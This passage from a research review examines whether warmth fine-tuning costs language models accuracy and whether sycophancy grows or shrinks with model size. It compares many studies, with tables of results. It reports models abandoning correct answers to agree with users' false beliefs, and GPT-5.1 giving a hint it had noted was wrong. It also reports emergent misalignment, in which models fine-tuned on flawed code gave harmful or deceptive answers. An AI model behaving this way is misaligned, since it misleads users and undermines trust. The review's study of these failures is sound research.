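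The link also varies between models. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the angle between the internal direction for warmth and the direction for complying with unsafe requests. The two were closely aligned in Llama-3.1-8B but not in the Mistral and Qwen models, even before any fine-tuning. Complying with a request differs from agreeing with a false belief, but if human text alone created such links, models trained on broadly similar text would probably be more alike.

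Agreement also takes several forms. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that agreeing to avoid conflict and agreeing to win approval produce distinct patterns of activity. A simple classifier could distinguish the kinds of agreement with 96.7% accuracy even when the situation alone prompted them, without an assigned persona. Warmth training could therefore strengthen one kind without affecting another, and a larger model might keep them more distinct.

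### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest evidence that larger models generalise more broadly from narrow examples is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no explanation. The tuned model gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

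The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. The code was the same, but it no longer implied a speaker with bad intentions. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not only the content of the messages. The invented example above involves the same kind of inference.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on flawed code with a copy trained on secure code, to control for fine-tuning itself. The gap between the copies grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67, but this correlation depends on the very large models. Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters.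 The researchers also used different learning rates for different models, so size was not the only thing that varied.

In 12 models trained on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Larger models also lost more on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of 0.72, which is the closest this research comes to measuring accuracy loss. After training on flawed code, however, truthfulness also fell in some runs of models as small as Llama-3.1-8B.

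Training on warm replies resembles training on flawed code or reckless advice in its mechanism, since in each case a model may infer a kind of speaker from narrow examples, and larger models seem to carry the inference further. But flawed code and reckless advice are bad in themselves, while the warm replies in the Oxford experiment were meant to keep every fact. In that respect they are closer to the secure code used as the harmless baseline. The research on flawed code and reckless advice therefore shows that larger models can generalise more from a speaker who is plainly doing wrong, but not whether a warm tone suggests a speaker who distorts the truth.

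The amount of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the broad effects usually appeared after a model had learned the coding task, and that stopping early avoided them while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. Betley and colleagues, who followed a 32B model through training, doubted that such simple measures would work. If broad effects also appear late in warmth training, the Oxford experiment's two passes through the data may be too few to show how much these effects grow with model size.

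### Testing the prediction

The Oxford results give little support to the prediction that larger models lose more accuracy at equal warmth. GPT-4o's odds of a wrong answer rose more than Llama-70B's on plain questions, but a social trade-off should matter least there. It should matter most when the user is sad and holds a false belief, and in that case Llama-8B lost more accuracy than Llama-70B.

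The warm models' errors also differ from human tact. Participants in the polite-speech experiment mostly dealt with the conflict by being vague, with answers such as "It wasn't terrible". The Oxford marking did not count vagueness alone as an error. A warm model that tells a sad user the Earth is flat is stating a falsehood, which looks more like a crude version of human tact than a faithful one. Shi and colleagues also attribute much of the loss in their similar experiment to the training conversations rather than the warm rewriting, so less of it could be due to a social trade-off.

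*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) prompted 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters to adopt agreeable and disagreeable personas, then compared how sycophantic they became. The difference between personas was large in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and smaller in both Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. Those four models show no steady trend with size, though each comes from a different family. Some small models were already so sycophantic that an agreeable persona could hardly make them more so, which could make the effect appear to grow with size.

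### Warm people who are honest

The main objection to the argument is that, even if larger models know more about people, human text also includes good doctors, teachers and old friends who are warm and say unwelcome things clearly. A model that predicts text better should be better at telling these people from flatterers and at recognising when each would speak up. It could then learn a warm and honest character, whereas a cruder model might have only a general association between friendly words and agreement.

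The character the model learns would depend on the examples. None of the six kinds of conversation in the Oxford training data was defined by a user being wrong, so the data may contain little evidence about whether the warm speaker is candid. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, and leave open whether this would preserve both qualities. If the argument about speakers is right, larger models should gain the most from such examples and lose the most without them.

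## Whether agreement with users' false beliefs rises or falls with size

In the Oxford experiment, warmth training reduced accuracy more when the user stated a false belief than on plain questions. We can therefore test two of the views by checking whether larger models agree with false beliefs more or less often. Larger models should keep correct answers more often when a user disputes them if they separate tone from content better, but less often if they learn human social trade-offs more faithfully. Researchers have measured this agreement in far more models than anyone has tuned for warmth, and some results show it rising with size while others show it falling.

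### Early results on opinions

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models of up to 52 billion parameters a short introduction from a user, including the user's views, and asked the models whether they agreed with a related claim. Larger models repeated the user's view more often. This pattern appeared even in models that had only been pretrained, and training on human preferences made little difference.

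In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found the same trend in Google's PaLM models, using questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning also raised agreement, by 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers were not sure why size had this effect, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion, in which case the trend would partly reflect reading comprehension.

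The trend did not hold for every developer's models. A 2023 forum post, *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, reports results from one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models. They sided with the user barely more than half the time, about the rate expected from guessing between two options, and larger models did so no more often. Two of OpenAI's further-trained models did side with users. Commenters suspected that the prompt wording or the choice of statistic explained the conflict with Perez and colleagues, but changing either made little difference, and the conflict remains unexplained.

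### Opinions and checkable facts

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates opinion sycophancy, which concerns matters of taste or value, from factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a verifiable answer. Only factual sycophancy counts as accuracy loss, because questions of taste or value have no correct answer.

Wei and colleagues also tested facts, using obviously false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest of their instruction-tuned models rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to agree with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too. These models are old, however, and in preliminary tests the researchers saw no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Bard, the commercial assistants of the time.

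Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, studied judgements about personal conduct, which fall between opinion and fact. They gave nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same situations in eight wordings. The models often sided with the user more when the user sought reassurance or expressed distress. Sensitivity to the wording did not fall steadily with size, and it varied widely among models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

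### Recent tests on factual questions

On plain facts, recent evidence mostly favours larger models. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 instruction-tuned models about 42,600 short factual questions. Each model answered a question alone, then with a correct suggestion from the user, then with a wrong one, in 21 wordings. Their sycophancy rate is

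(right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion) / (all answers that were right without a suggestion)

This rate fell with size, mostly between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and then flattened. The smallest model in the Oxford experiment has 8 billion parameters, so the experiment mostly covers sizes where the trend is flat. Larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested a different wrong answer.

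The user's wording mattered at every model size. When the user wrote "we think the answer is X", as if the model shared the opinion, average accuracy fell from about 57% to 28%. Claims of expertise had much less effect.

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 versions of open models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one right and one wrong option. Like Yao and colleagues, they separated a model's initial preference for the right answer (the lead) from how much the user's claim shifts that preference (the push).

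Switching fell clearly with size in instruction-tuned models, even on questions where a model's lead was relatively small, but stayed roughly flat in raw models. The table shows the median change from the smallest to the largest model in a family, in units of log-probability.

| Version | Change in lead | Change in resistance to the push |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | +2.88 | −0.85 |
| Instruction-tuned | +7.68 | +1.44 |

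Most of the larger tuned models' advantage came from their higher initial confidence in the right answer. Neither view quite predicts this. A model can be more accurate on facts, and so less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, while still having just as strong a tendency to agree with users.

Sycophancy also depends on more than size within a model family. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) scored five Qwen models on how strongly they resisted sycophancy. Within one generation, the 2B model scored 2.6 and the 4B model 6.4. Within another, the 7B model scored 13.7 and the 14B model 19.3. But a 4B model from a third generation scored 13.1, about twice the other 4B model's score and close to the 7B model's.

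### Repeated pressure

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when a user keeps up pressure for five turns. In the debate test, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. In another test, the user asked a question containing a false premise and kept insisting on that premise. The scores below are roughly the number of turns for which each instruction-tuned model held out.

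| Model | Debate | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 1.90 |

Larger models did better in both tests, but the gain was far greater in the debates. The debates partly test how well a model follows instructions, because it is told which side to take, so this gain doesn't clearly reverse the early finding on opinions. When Hong and colleagues told the models to argue as a person called Andrew, the 7B Qwen's debate score rose to 4.02, close to the 72B model's 4.93. The same prompt did not help the 7B model with false premises. Its weakness in debate therefore looks more like trouble keeping to a role than a strong tendency to agree.

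Increasing model size from 14 to 72 billion parameters made almost no difference on false premises, which are closer to the Oxford test. This resembles the flattening that Seo and colleagues found with a single message.

Tests that use a single message can give different results from tests that use several. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that read both images and text. In a single message, an appeal to authority swayed them more than an appeal to what other people think, but it swayed them less when the pressure continued over several messages. A model that resists a first objection may still give in to the fourth, so the effect of size may differ between the two kinds of test.

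### A steep fall in six vision-language models

The steepest fall in sycophancy with size is in *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026). Six models, from 450 million to 8 billion parameters, scored how well 173,810 generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. The researchers call a rating sycophantic if it is at least 70 out of 100 but the model's reasons mention less than 30% of the description's details, weighted by how distinctive they are. The rate of sycophantic ratings was 22.3% in the smallest model and 6.0% in one of the two 7B models, and its correlation with the logarithm of size was −0.96.

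No user expresses an opinion in this test, so it measures unjustified praise rather than yielding to a user's view. The correlation also depends heavily on the smallest model. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about −0.71, which could easily arise by chance with five models. The six models all come from different families, and the two 7B models differ by 4.5 points. The result adds little to what the question-answering studies show.

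### A rise on hard mathematics

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) reports the opposite trend on the 100 problems with the longest solutions in a school mathematics test. Each prompt included a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated. GPT-3.5 never gave the user's answer, while the much newer GPT-5.1 gave it eight times. Chang argues that following a wrong hint takes ability, because the model has to build a plausible argument for it.

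The whole rise comes from those eight answers. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a split of eight to none (the probability is about 0.7% by Fisher's exact test), but the comparison involves only two models, from different generations and of undisclosed size. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports identical figures, so it appears to describe the same runs rather than independently confirm the result.

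The eight failures also fit Chang's explanation poorly. In each, GPT-5.1 worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hint as its final answer without arguing for it. GPT-3.5 got 57 of the 100 problems wrong but never gave the user's answer. This measure counts such errors as resistance, although a weak model can make them on its own.

The order reverses on a broader set of 500 mostly easier problems. With the same plain prompt, GPT-3.5 followed the hint 68% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. GPT-5.1 followed it 11.4% of the time, but its prompt told it to trust its own verified result. For GPT-3.5 with an added checking system, Chang reports 0% in one table and 24% to 32% in another for the same set of problems. This inconsistency leaves little basis for judging how difficulty changed GPT-3.5's behaviour.

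### How the starting error rate can create a false trend

Suppose a small model answers 40% of questions correctly and a large one 90%, and both are equally easy to sway. When a user suggests a wrong answer, each model gives up 20% of its correct answers and adopts the suggestion on 60% of the questions it would have got wrong anyway. Neither corrects any of its mistakes.

| Invented model | Correct without a suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Fall in accuracy (points) | Answers matching the user | Correct answers abandoned |
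|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 32% | 8 | 44% | 20% |
| Large | 90% | 72% | 18 | 24% | 20% |

The large model looks more than twice as sycophantic as the small one if we measure sycophancy by the fall in accuracy, but about half as sycophantic if we measure it by the share of answers that match the user's. Both differences come entirely from how accurate the models were at the start.

Seo and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only abandoned correct answers, but their measure still depends on how hard the questions are that each model gets right. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and both models abandon 10% of their correct answers on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. The small model gets 360 easy and 40 hard questions right, and abandons 52 of those 400 answers, or 13%. The large one gets 500 easy and 400 hard questions right, and abandons 210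 of those 900, or 23%. The large model looks easier to sway only because more of its correct answers are to hard questions.

Those rates are close to real ones. In geography, history and science, the models tested by Seo and colleagues abandoned over 40% of their correct answers on the hardest questions and around 10% on the easiest. This bias makes larger models look worse, so agreement with users' false beliefs may fall more with size than the researchers found.

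*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar effect of certainty in 11 of the most advanced models. Pressure had several times more effect on questions where the model was close to undecided. But in the models that pressure affected most, about half of the total effect came from questions they had answered with certainty, so greater knowledge doesn't fully protect a model.

Starting rates also complicate comparisons between strong models. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave way 18.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 13.0%. The paper attributes the difference to a ceiling, because GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to accept statements as true that pressure could hardly make it more so. However, across all six models studied, the starting rate barely predicted how often a model gave way, so the ceiling may not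 fully explain the difference.

Persuasive content may also affect larger models differently from a bare assertion, because an argument can mislead a model only if the model can follow it. De Marez and colleagues cite Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), who found that explanations attached to the options swayed larger Llama 2 chat models more than smaller ones.

### Tuning can change the trend

None of these studies tuned a model for personality, so they show how readily models of different sizes agree with users' false beliefs, not how much warmth training would add. A large model could agree less often than a small one and still lose more accuracy from warmth training, for example if its rate of agreement rose from 10% to 25% while the small model's rose from 40% to 50%.

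The same change to a prompt can increase agreement much more in some models than in others. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a short profile of the user before messages designed to invite agreement, and counted agreement only when the user's claim needed correcting. The profile raised the rate of agreement in all 14 models tested, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Neither of these models' sizes is public, so we can learn little from this range about the effect of size.

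Instruction tuning offers a closer comparison, because researchers can test the same model before and after it. De Marez and colleagues tested 23 such pairs, measuring each model's rate of switching under the kind of pressure that affected it most. Tuning lowered this rate in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Where tuning raised the rate in models below 7 billion parameters, the median rise was 42 points.

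Hong and colleagues compared raw and tuned versions of the models in their debates too. The table shows how often a model that defended its assigned position in the first turn still defended it in the second.

| Model | Raw | Instruction-tuned | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 71.4% | 14.5% | −56.9 |
| Llama 8B | 93.9% | 45.0% | −48.9 |
| Gemma 9B | 91.7% | 86.3% | −5.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 100.0% | 97.9% | −2.1 |
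| Llama 70B | 100.0% | 99.0% | −1.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 89.1% | 100.0% | +10.9 |

The two smallest models lost about half their consistency or more, while the three largest lost almost none or gained some. But Gemma, which is nearly the same size as the 8B Llama, lost only 5 points. The pattern also doesn't hold on false premises, where tuning helped Qwen slightly at all three sizes and harmed Llama at both of its sizes. Llama's drop was larger at 70B (from 2.40 turns to 1.90) than at 8B (from 1.59 to 1.45).

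The same training data can have opposite effects on models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples in which the truth of a claim had nothing to do with the user's opinion. The larger models then rejected almost all wrong sums, whatever the user said, while the 8B model began agreeing with all of them. The researchers suspect that the 8B model was too small to tell whether the claims were true, and so could not learn what the examples were meant to teach.

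Instruction tuning and training against sycophancy have different aims from warmth training, which also starts from a finished assistant. If warmth training adds the same push toward agreement at every size, larger models should lose less accuracy, because fewer of their answers are close to switching. If larger models learn a stronger habit of sparing the user, the added push could grow faster with size than the correct answer's lead, and they could lose more. Measuring the lead and the push on the same questions before and after warmth training would show which happens, but the existing studies of size measured them only in models without that training.

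## The case that training data and method matter more than size

Studies of size usually keep the training data fixed and change the model. Shi and colleagues instead trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on several versions of the data, including the neutral control that the Oxford experiment lacked. They conclude that much of the accuracy loss blamed on warmth comes from the training conversations.

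### The neutral control

Shi and colleagues rebuilt the Oxford training set at about ten times the size, balancing 15,870 conversations from the same ShareGPT collection across the same six kinds. They kept ChatGPT's original replies for the neutral version and rewrote them with the Oxford warmth instructions for the warm version. In a third version, the replies are direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm when the user seems mistaken, professional for medical, legal and safety matters, and warm for personal troubles.

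They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size on each version, using LoRA with identical settings, and gave every trained copy 11 tests. One test, MASK, pressures a model to assert something false, for example by asking for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. The honesty score depends on whether the reply contradicts the answer the model gives without pressure. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points.

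| Test | Llama neutral | Llama warm | Qwen neutral | Qwen warm | DeepSeek neutral | DeepSeek warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0 | −3 | −6 | −5 | −8 | −1 |
| HumanEval (code) | +1 | +4 | −13 | −13 | −2 | +3 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
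| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | −1 | −2 | −12 | −14 | −10 | −10 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| BeaverTails (safe replies) | +3 | −2 | −6 | −4 | −1 | −4 |

The tenth test measures sycophancy on questions of opinion, so it doesn't measure accuracy. In the eleventh, CounselBench, GPT-4o rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5. Warm training raised that rating by 0.81 in Llama and 0.94 in DeepSeek but only 0.05 in Qwen, which started highest.

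The Oxford experiment also used TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Averaged over those three tests and all three models, the neutral copies lost 6.3 points and the warm copies lost 5.9, so warm wording added nothing to the average loss. On TriviaQA, the warm Llama and the warm Qwen each scored 4 points below their neutral copies. Warm wording may have caused that gap, but with 500 questions, a gap that size could also be chance.

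The 14-point fall in Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score may reflect how much working the tuned model writes out rather than how well it can calculate. The model starts at 39% here, while the Oxford researchers measured 77% for it. The sample prompt that Shi and colleagues print for this test asks for a bare number in a fixed format, which discourages the model from working through the problem. In a separate experiment, adding the Oxford warmth instructions as a system prompt, without any tuning, raised Llama's score to 65%, and a prompt is unlikely to have improved its arithmetic.

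DeepSeek's 27-point fall probably has a similar cause. This model is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate the long written reasoning of a larger DeepSeek model. ShareGPT replies contain no such reasoning, so training on them may teach the model to skip it. The ordinary Qwen3-8B has the same size and pretraining, yet its neutral copy gained a point on this test, so size cannot explain the difference, though the two models' earlier post-training can.

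### A training set matched to the tests

Shi and colleagues attribute the neutral copies' losses to a mismatch between ShareGPT, which is mostly long chats, and the tests, which mostly ask single questions about facts or reasoning. To check this, they built a second set of 4,803 examples on the same subjects as the tests, mostly from the training portions of public data sets. GPT-4o wrote two versions of the replies, one warm throughout and one with a tone that depended on the task.

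Most losses shrank. The table averages the changes on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, in percentage points.

| Training data | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, neutral | −4.3 | −5.7 | −9.0 |
| ShareGPT, warm | −6.0 | −6.3 | −5.3 |
| Matched set, warm | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Changing the data thus reduced the warm models' average loss from about 6 points to less than 1, without any change in size. In the Oxford experiment, the average losses of the 8B and 70B Llama models differed by only 0.6 points. The two studies used different tests and contexts, so the comparison is loose, but the results are what one would expect if data mattered more than size.

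It is less clear that the mismatch was responsible. The matched set gives the models practice on some of the tests, which could offset forgetting. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because the set contains no TriviaQA or TruthfulQA questions and the models held up on those tests too. But the matched set is also less than a third the size of the ShareGPT set, so at 32 examples per training step it gives about 150 steps rather than about 500. Shi and colleagues did not try a random ShareGPT sample of the same size (4,803 conversations), which would have separated the effect of the data's subject from the effect of its amount. The matched set also has no neutral version.

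The models also gained less warmth from it. Their CounselBench ratings changed by +0.14 (Llama), −0.39 (Qwen) and +0.09 (DeepSeek), far smaller gains than Llama and DeepSeek made after the warm ShareGPT training. CounselBench contains only 100 distinct questions, all about mental health, so it is a narrow measure of warmth. Still, the models' accuracy may have improved partly because they were made less warm.

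The exception was honesty. Warm training on the matched set lowered the MASK score by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. With 125 prompts, chance could explain Qwen's fall but not Llama's. Training on the same user messages, but with replies whose tone depended on the task, changed the score by −8, +20 and −6 points respectively. Because the user messages were identical, a mismatch between training and test questions cannot explain the gap between the two versions, so the style of the replies must have mattered. The gap could come from the firm corrections of mistaken users, which make up 15% of the task-dependent version, rather than from the absence of warmth elsewhere.

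### Warm prompts, emotional users and reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues state in their abstract that warmth "is not the root cause", but their prompting experiment is the best evidence against putting it so strongly. They gave the Oxford warmth instructions to two untuned models and compared the results with those from a minimal prompt that forbids emotional language.

| Model | Test | Minimal prompt | Warm prompt | Warmth only for emotional topics |
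|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 74.3% | 57.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 55.0% | 42.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66.4% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TruthfulQA | 82.0% | 80.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MedQA | 75.6% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

These models were not trained further, so neither forgetting nor mismatched data can explain Llama's 16-point drop on TruthfulQA. Some of GPT-4o-mini's drop on TriviaQA may come from the marking, which requires an exact match and can penalise a correct answer that is worded more loosely. Asking for warmth only on emotional topics avoided the losses in both models, but it made GPT-4o-mini's counselling replies less empathetic than the minimal prompt did.

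Another experiment added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 test questions. These sentences lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 4 points in the original Llama and 5 in the copy trained for warmth on the matched set. On medical reasoning, the original lost 14 points and the warm copy lost 4. In the Oxford results, sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models, but this experiment was a weak test of that effect because its warm copies were barely warmer than the originals.

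The reinforcement learning experiment is even smaller, with only one run on Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote eight replies to each of 3,000 emotional messages, and a second model scored them for understanding the user's feelings, expressing care and meeting the user's need. The reward also included a general quality rating that covered accuracy, but the scoring model had no correct answer to check against.

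After 500 steps, the CounselBench rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points, while GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores did not change. The fall on TriviaQA is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the fall on MASK is well within that range. Shi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it shows little beyond the fact that an empathy reward can leave most test scores intact.

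### Why the Oxford cold control found no loss

In the Oxford cold control, however, models trained on terse replies to the same conversations lost little or no accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues took this to rule out the training data as the cause of the warm models' losses. The table compares the settings they used for models with downloadable weights to those of Shi and colleagues.

| | Oxford | Shi and colleagues |
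|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 1,617, seen twice | 15,870, seen once |
| Training steps | about 200 | about 500 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 16 |
| Control replies | warm rewrites made terse | ChatGPT's originals |
| Form of answer | free text | mostly multiple choice, exact match or code |

The step counts assume that each conversation is one training example. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a rough measure of how far training can move a model, and by that measure Shi and colleagues trained about five times as hard as the Oxford team. The Oxford training may have been too mild to do general damage, as the scaling laws for forgetting would suggest, while the later training may have been strong enough to do some.

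The two controls also have different weaknesses. The cold control holds any rewriting errors constant, but terse training may itself improve accuracy and so hide some forgetting. The neutral control avoids that problem, but its copies learned from unedited ChatGPT replies, while the warm copies learned from rewritten ones. The warm DeepSeek copy beat the neutral one on logic, code and trivia, where a friendly tone should not help. Rewriting may have improved the training text, in which case the neutral control overstates the harm from training on conversations alone.

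The Oxford cold control is weaker than it looks for GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues found cold training unstable at the warm model's learning-rate multiplier of 0.25, so they reduced it to 0.1. Some of the cold model's better accuracy could come from this gentler training.

A model can keep its exam scores while giving more wrong answers in conversation, as Mistral-Small did. Shi and colleagues tested TruthfulQA as a choice between two options and MedQA as multiple choice, so they could have missed a loss that appears only in free text. They may also have suppressed the warmth they were testing. The original Llama's scores in their training experiment match its scores under the minimal prompt on 10 of the 11 tests, which suggests that the tuned models also answered under that prompt's instruction to avoid emotional language. They certainly tested the reinforcement learning model with that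 instruction.

Finally, none of the factual questions in their main tests included a mistaken answer from the user. The Oxford models lost the most accuracy when users gave mistaken answers, and a learned social trade-off should appear in that situation before it appears in ordinary trivia questions.

The findings are compatible. Shi and colleagues show that an 8B model can lose several points of accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning with no change of tone, so comparing a warm model with its original does not measure the harm from warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues show that, after mild training on the same conversations, warm models make more mistakes than terse ones, especially when the user is sad or mistaken. Neither study shows how much accuracy a neutral control would lose under those conditions.

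### LoRA and full fine-tuning

When large models are tuned with one method and small models with another, the effect of the method can look like an effect of size. The Oxford experiment has this problem because only GPT-4o received full fine-tuning.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama-2-7B. It measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. After long training on programming problems, the fully tuned model scored 41.4% and a LoRA model of rank 64 scored 50.9%. After training on mathematics data, the scores were nearly equal, at 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for LoRA at rank 256. LoRA models of lower rank forgot less but also learned less.

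*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both fit the new data equally well. If full fine-tuning made GPT-4o forget more, its measured loss is higher than its size alone would explain, and the Oxford results understate any protection that size gives. But LoRA can forget more at high learning rates, so the bias could also run the other way. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), penalizing changes to the weights during LoRA tuning recovered roughly 4 points of lost accuracy.

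### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Commercial laboratories can afford reinforcement learning on large models, while outside researchers mostly use supervised fine-tuning on small ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

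Their explanation is how far each method moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this by the KL divergence, averaged over prompts x:

D = Σ π₀(y | x) · ln [ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

The sum is over possible answers y, where π₀ is the original model's probability of giving each answer and π is the tuned model's. If the original model gives two good answers 50% of the time each and tuning doesn't change that, D is 0. If tuning changes the split to 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51, although the answers are just as good. Reinforcement learning rewards any good answer, so the model can favour those it already gives. Imitation trains it to give the particular answers in the data, even if they are very different from its own.

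In the language models, a curve based on D, the distance a model moved from the original, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image experiment it explained 96%, and a model trained by imitation on the correct labels closest to the original model's answers forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. The distance moved therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

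This affects several comparisons by size. GPT-4o in the Oxford experiment and the 70B model in *BIG5-CHAT* were trained largely on their own writing, which should have kept D small, so they may look robust only because the training text suited them. However, Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, whereas a reward for empathy may keep a model close to its original and still teach it to agree with mistaken users, which is a learned habit rather than forgetting.

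### Very long pretraining

Even two models from one family can differ in how much text they were trained on relative to their size. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of the open model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, though, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on several tests than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion.

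To find out why, the researchers pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Longer pretraining thus makes a model better but more fragile, and past some point the fragility outweighs the improvement.

Developers often train small models on as much text as large ones, so small models get far more text per parameter. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A 70B model trained on the same amount would get about 210 per parameter. If fragility depends on this ratio, the 8B model's 8.6-point fall on MMLU after warmth training could come from its heavy pretraining rather than its size itself.

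There is little evidence for this in larger models. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 tokens per parameter. That result fits an explanation based on the ratio of tokens to parameters, but it also fits the simpler explanation that larger models are more robust.

### Steering strength at one size

Editing a model's internal activity can cause very different accuracy losses in the same model. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied an older neuron-editing method, similar to the one Chen and colleagues used on Qwen, to Llama-3-8B. The unedited model scored 75.4% on GSM8K, and the loss from editing ranged from 5 points for high conscientiousness to 66 for low openness.

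Zheng and colleagues then edited only the neurons that differed most clearly between the two levels of a trait, about 700 instead of 20,000. The table shows the results for high agreeableness, the setting closest to warmth.

| Method | Neurons edited | Agreeableness (out of 10) | Fluency (out of 10) | GSM8K loss | TriviaQA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 21,008 | 9.64 | 9.72 | 15.1 points | 5.4 points |
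| Sparse | 661 | 9.47 | 8.98 | 5.8 points | 1.2 points |

The sparse method produced an almost equally strong personality and cut the loss of mathematics accuracy by more than half, but it made the text somewhat less fluent.

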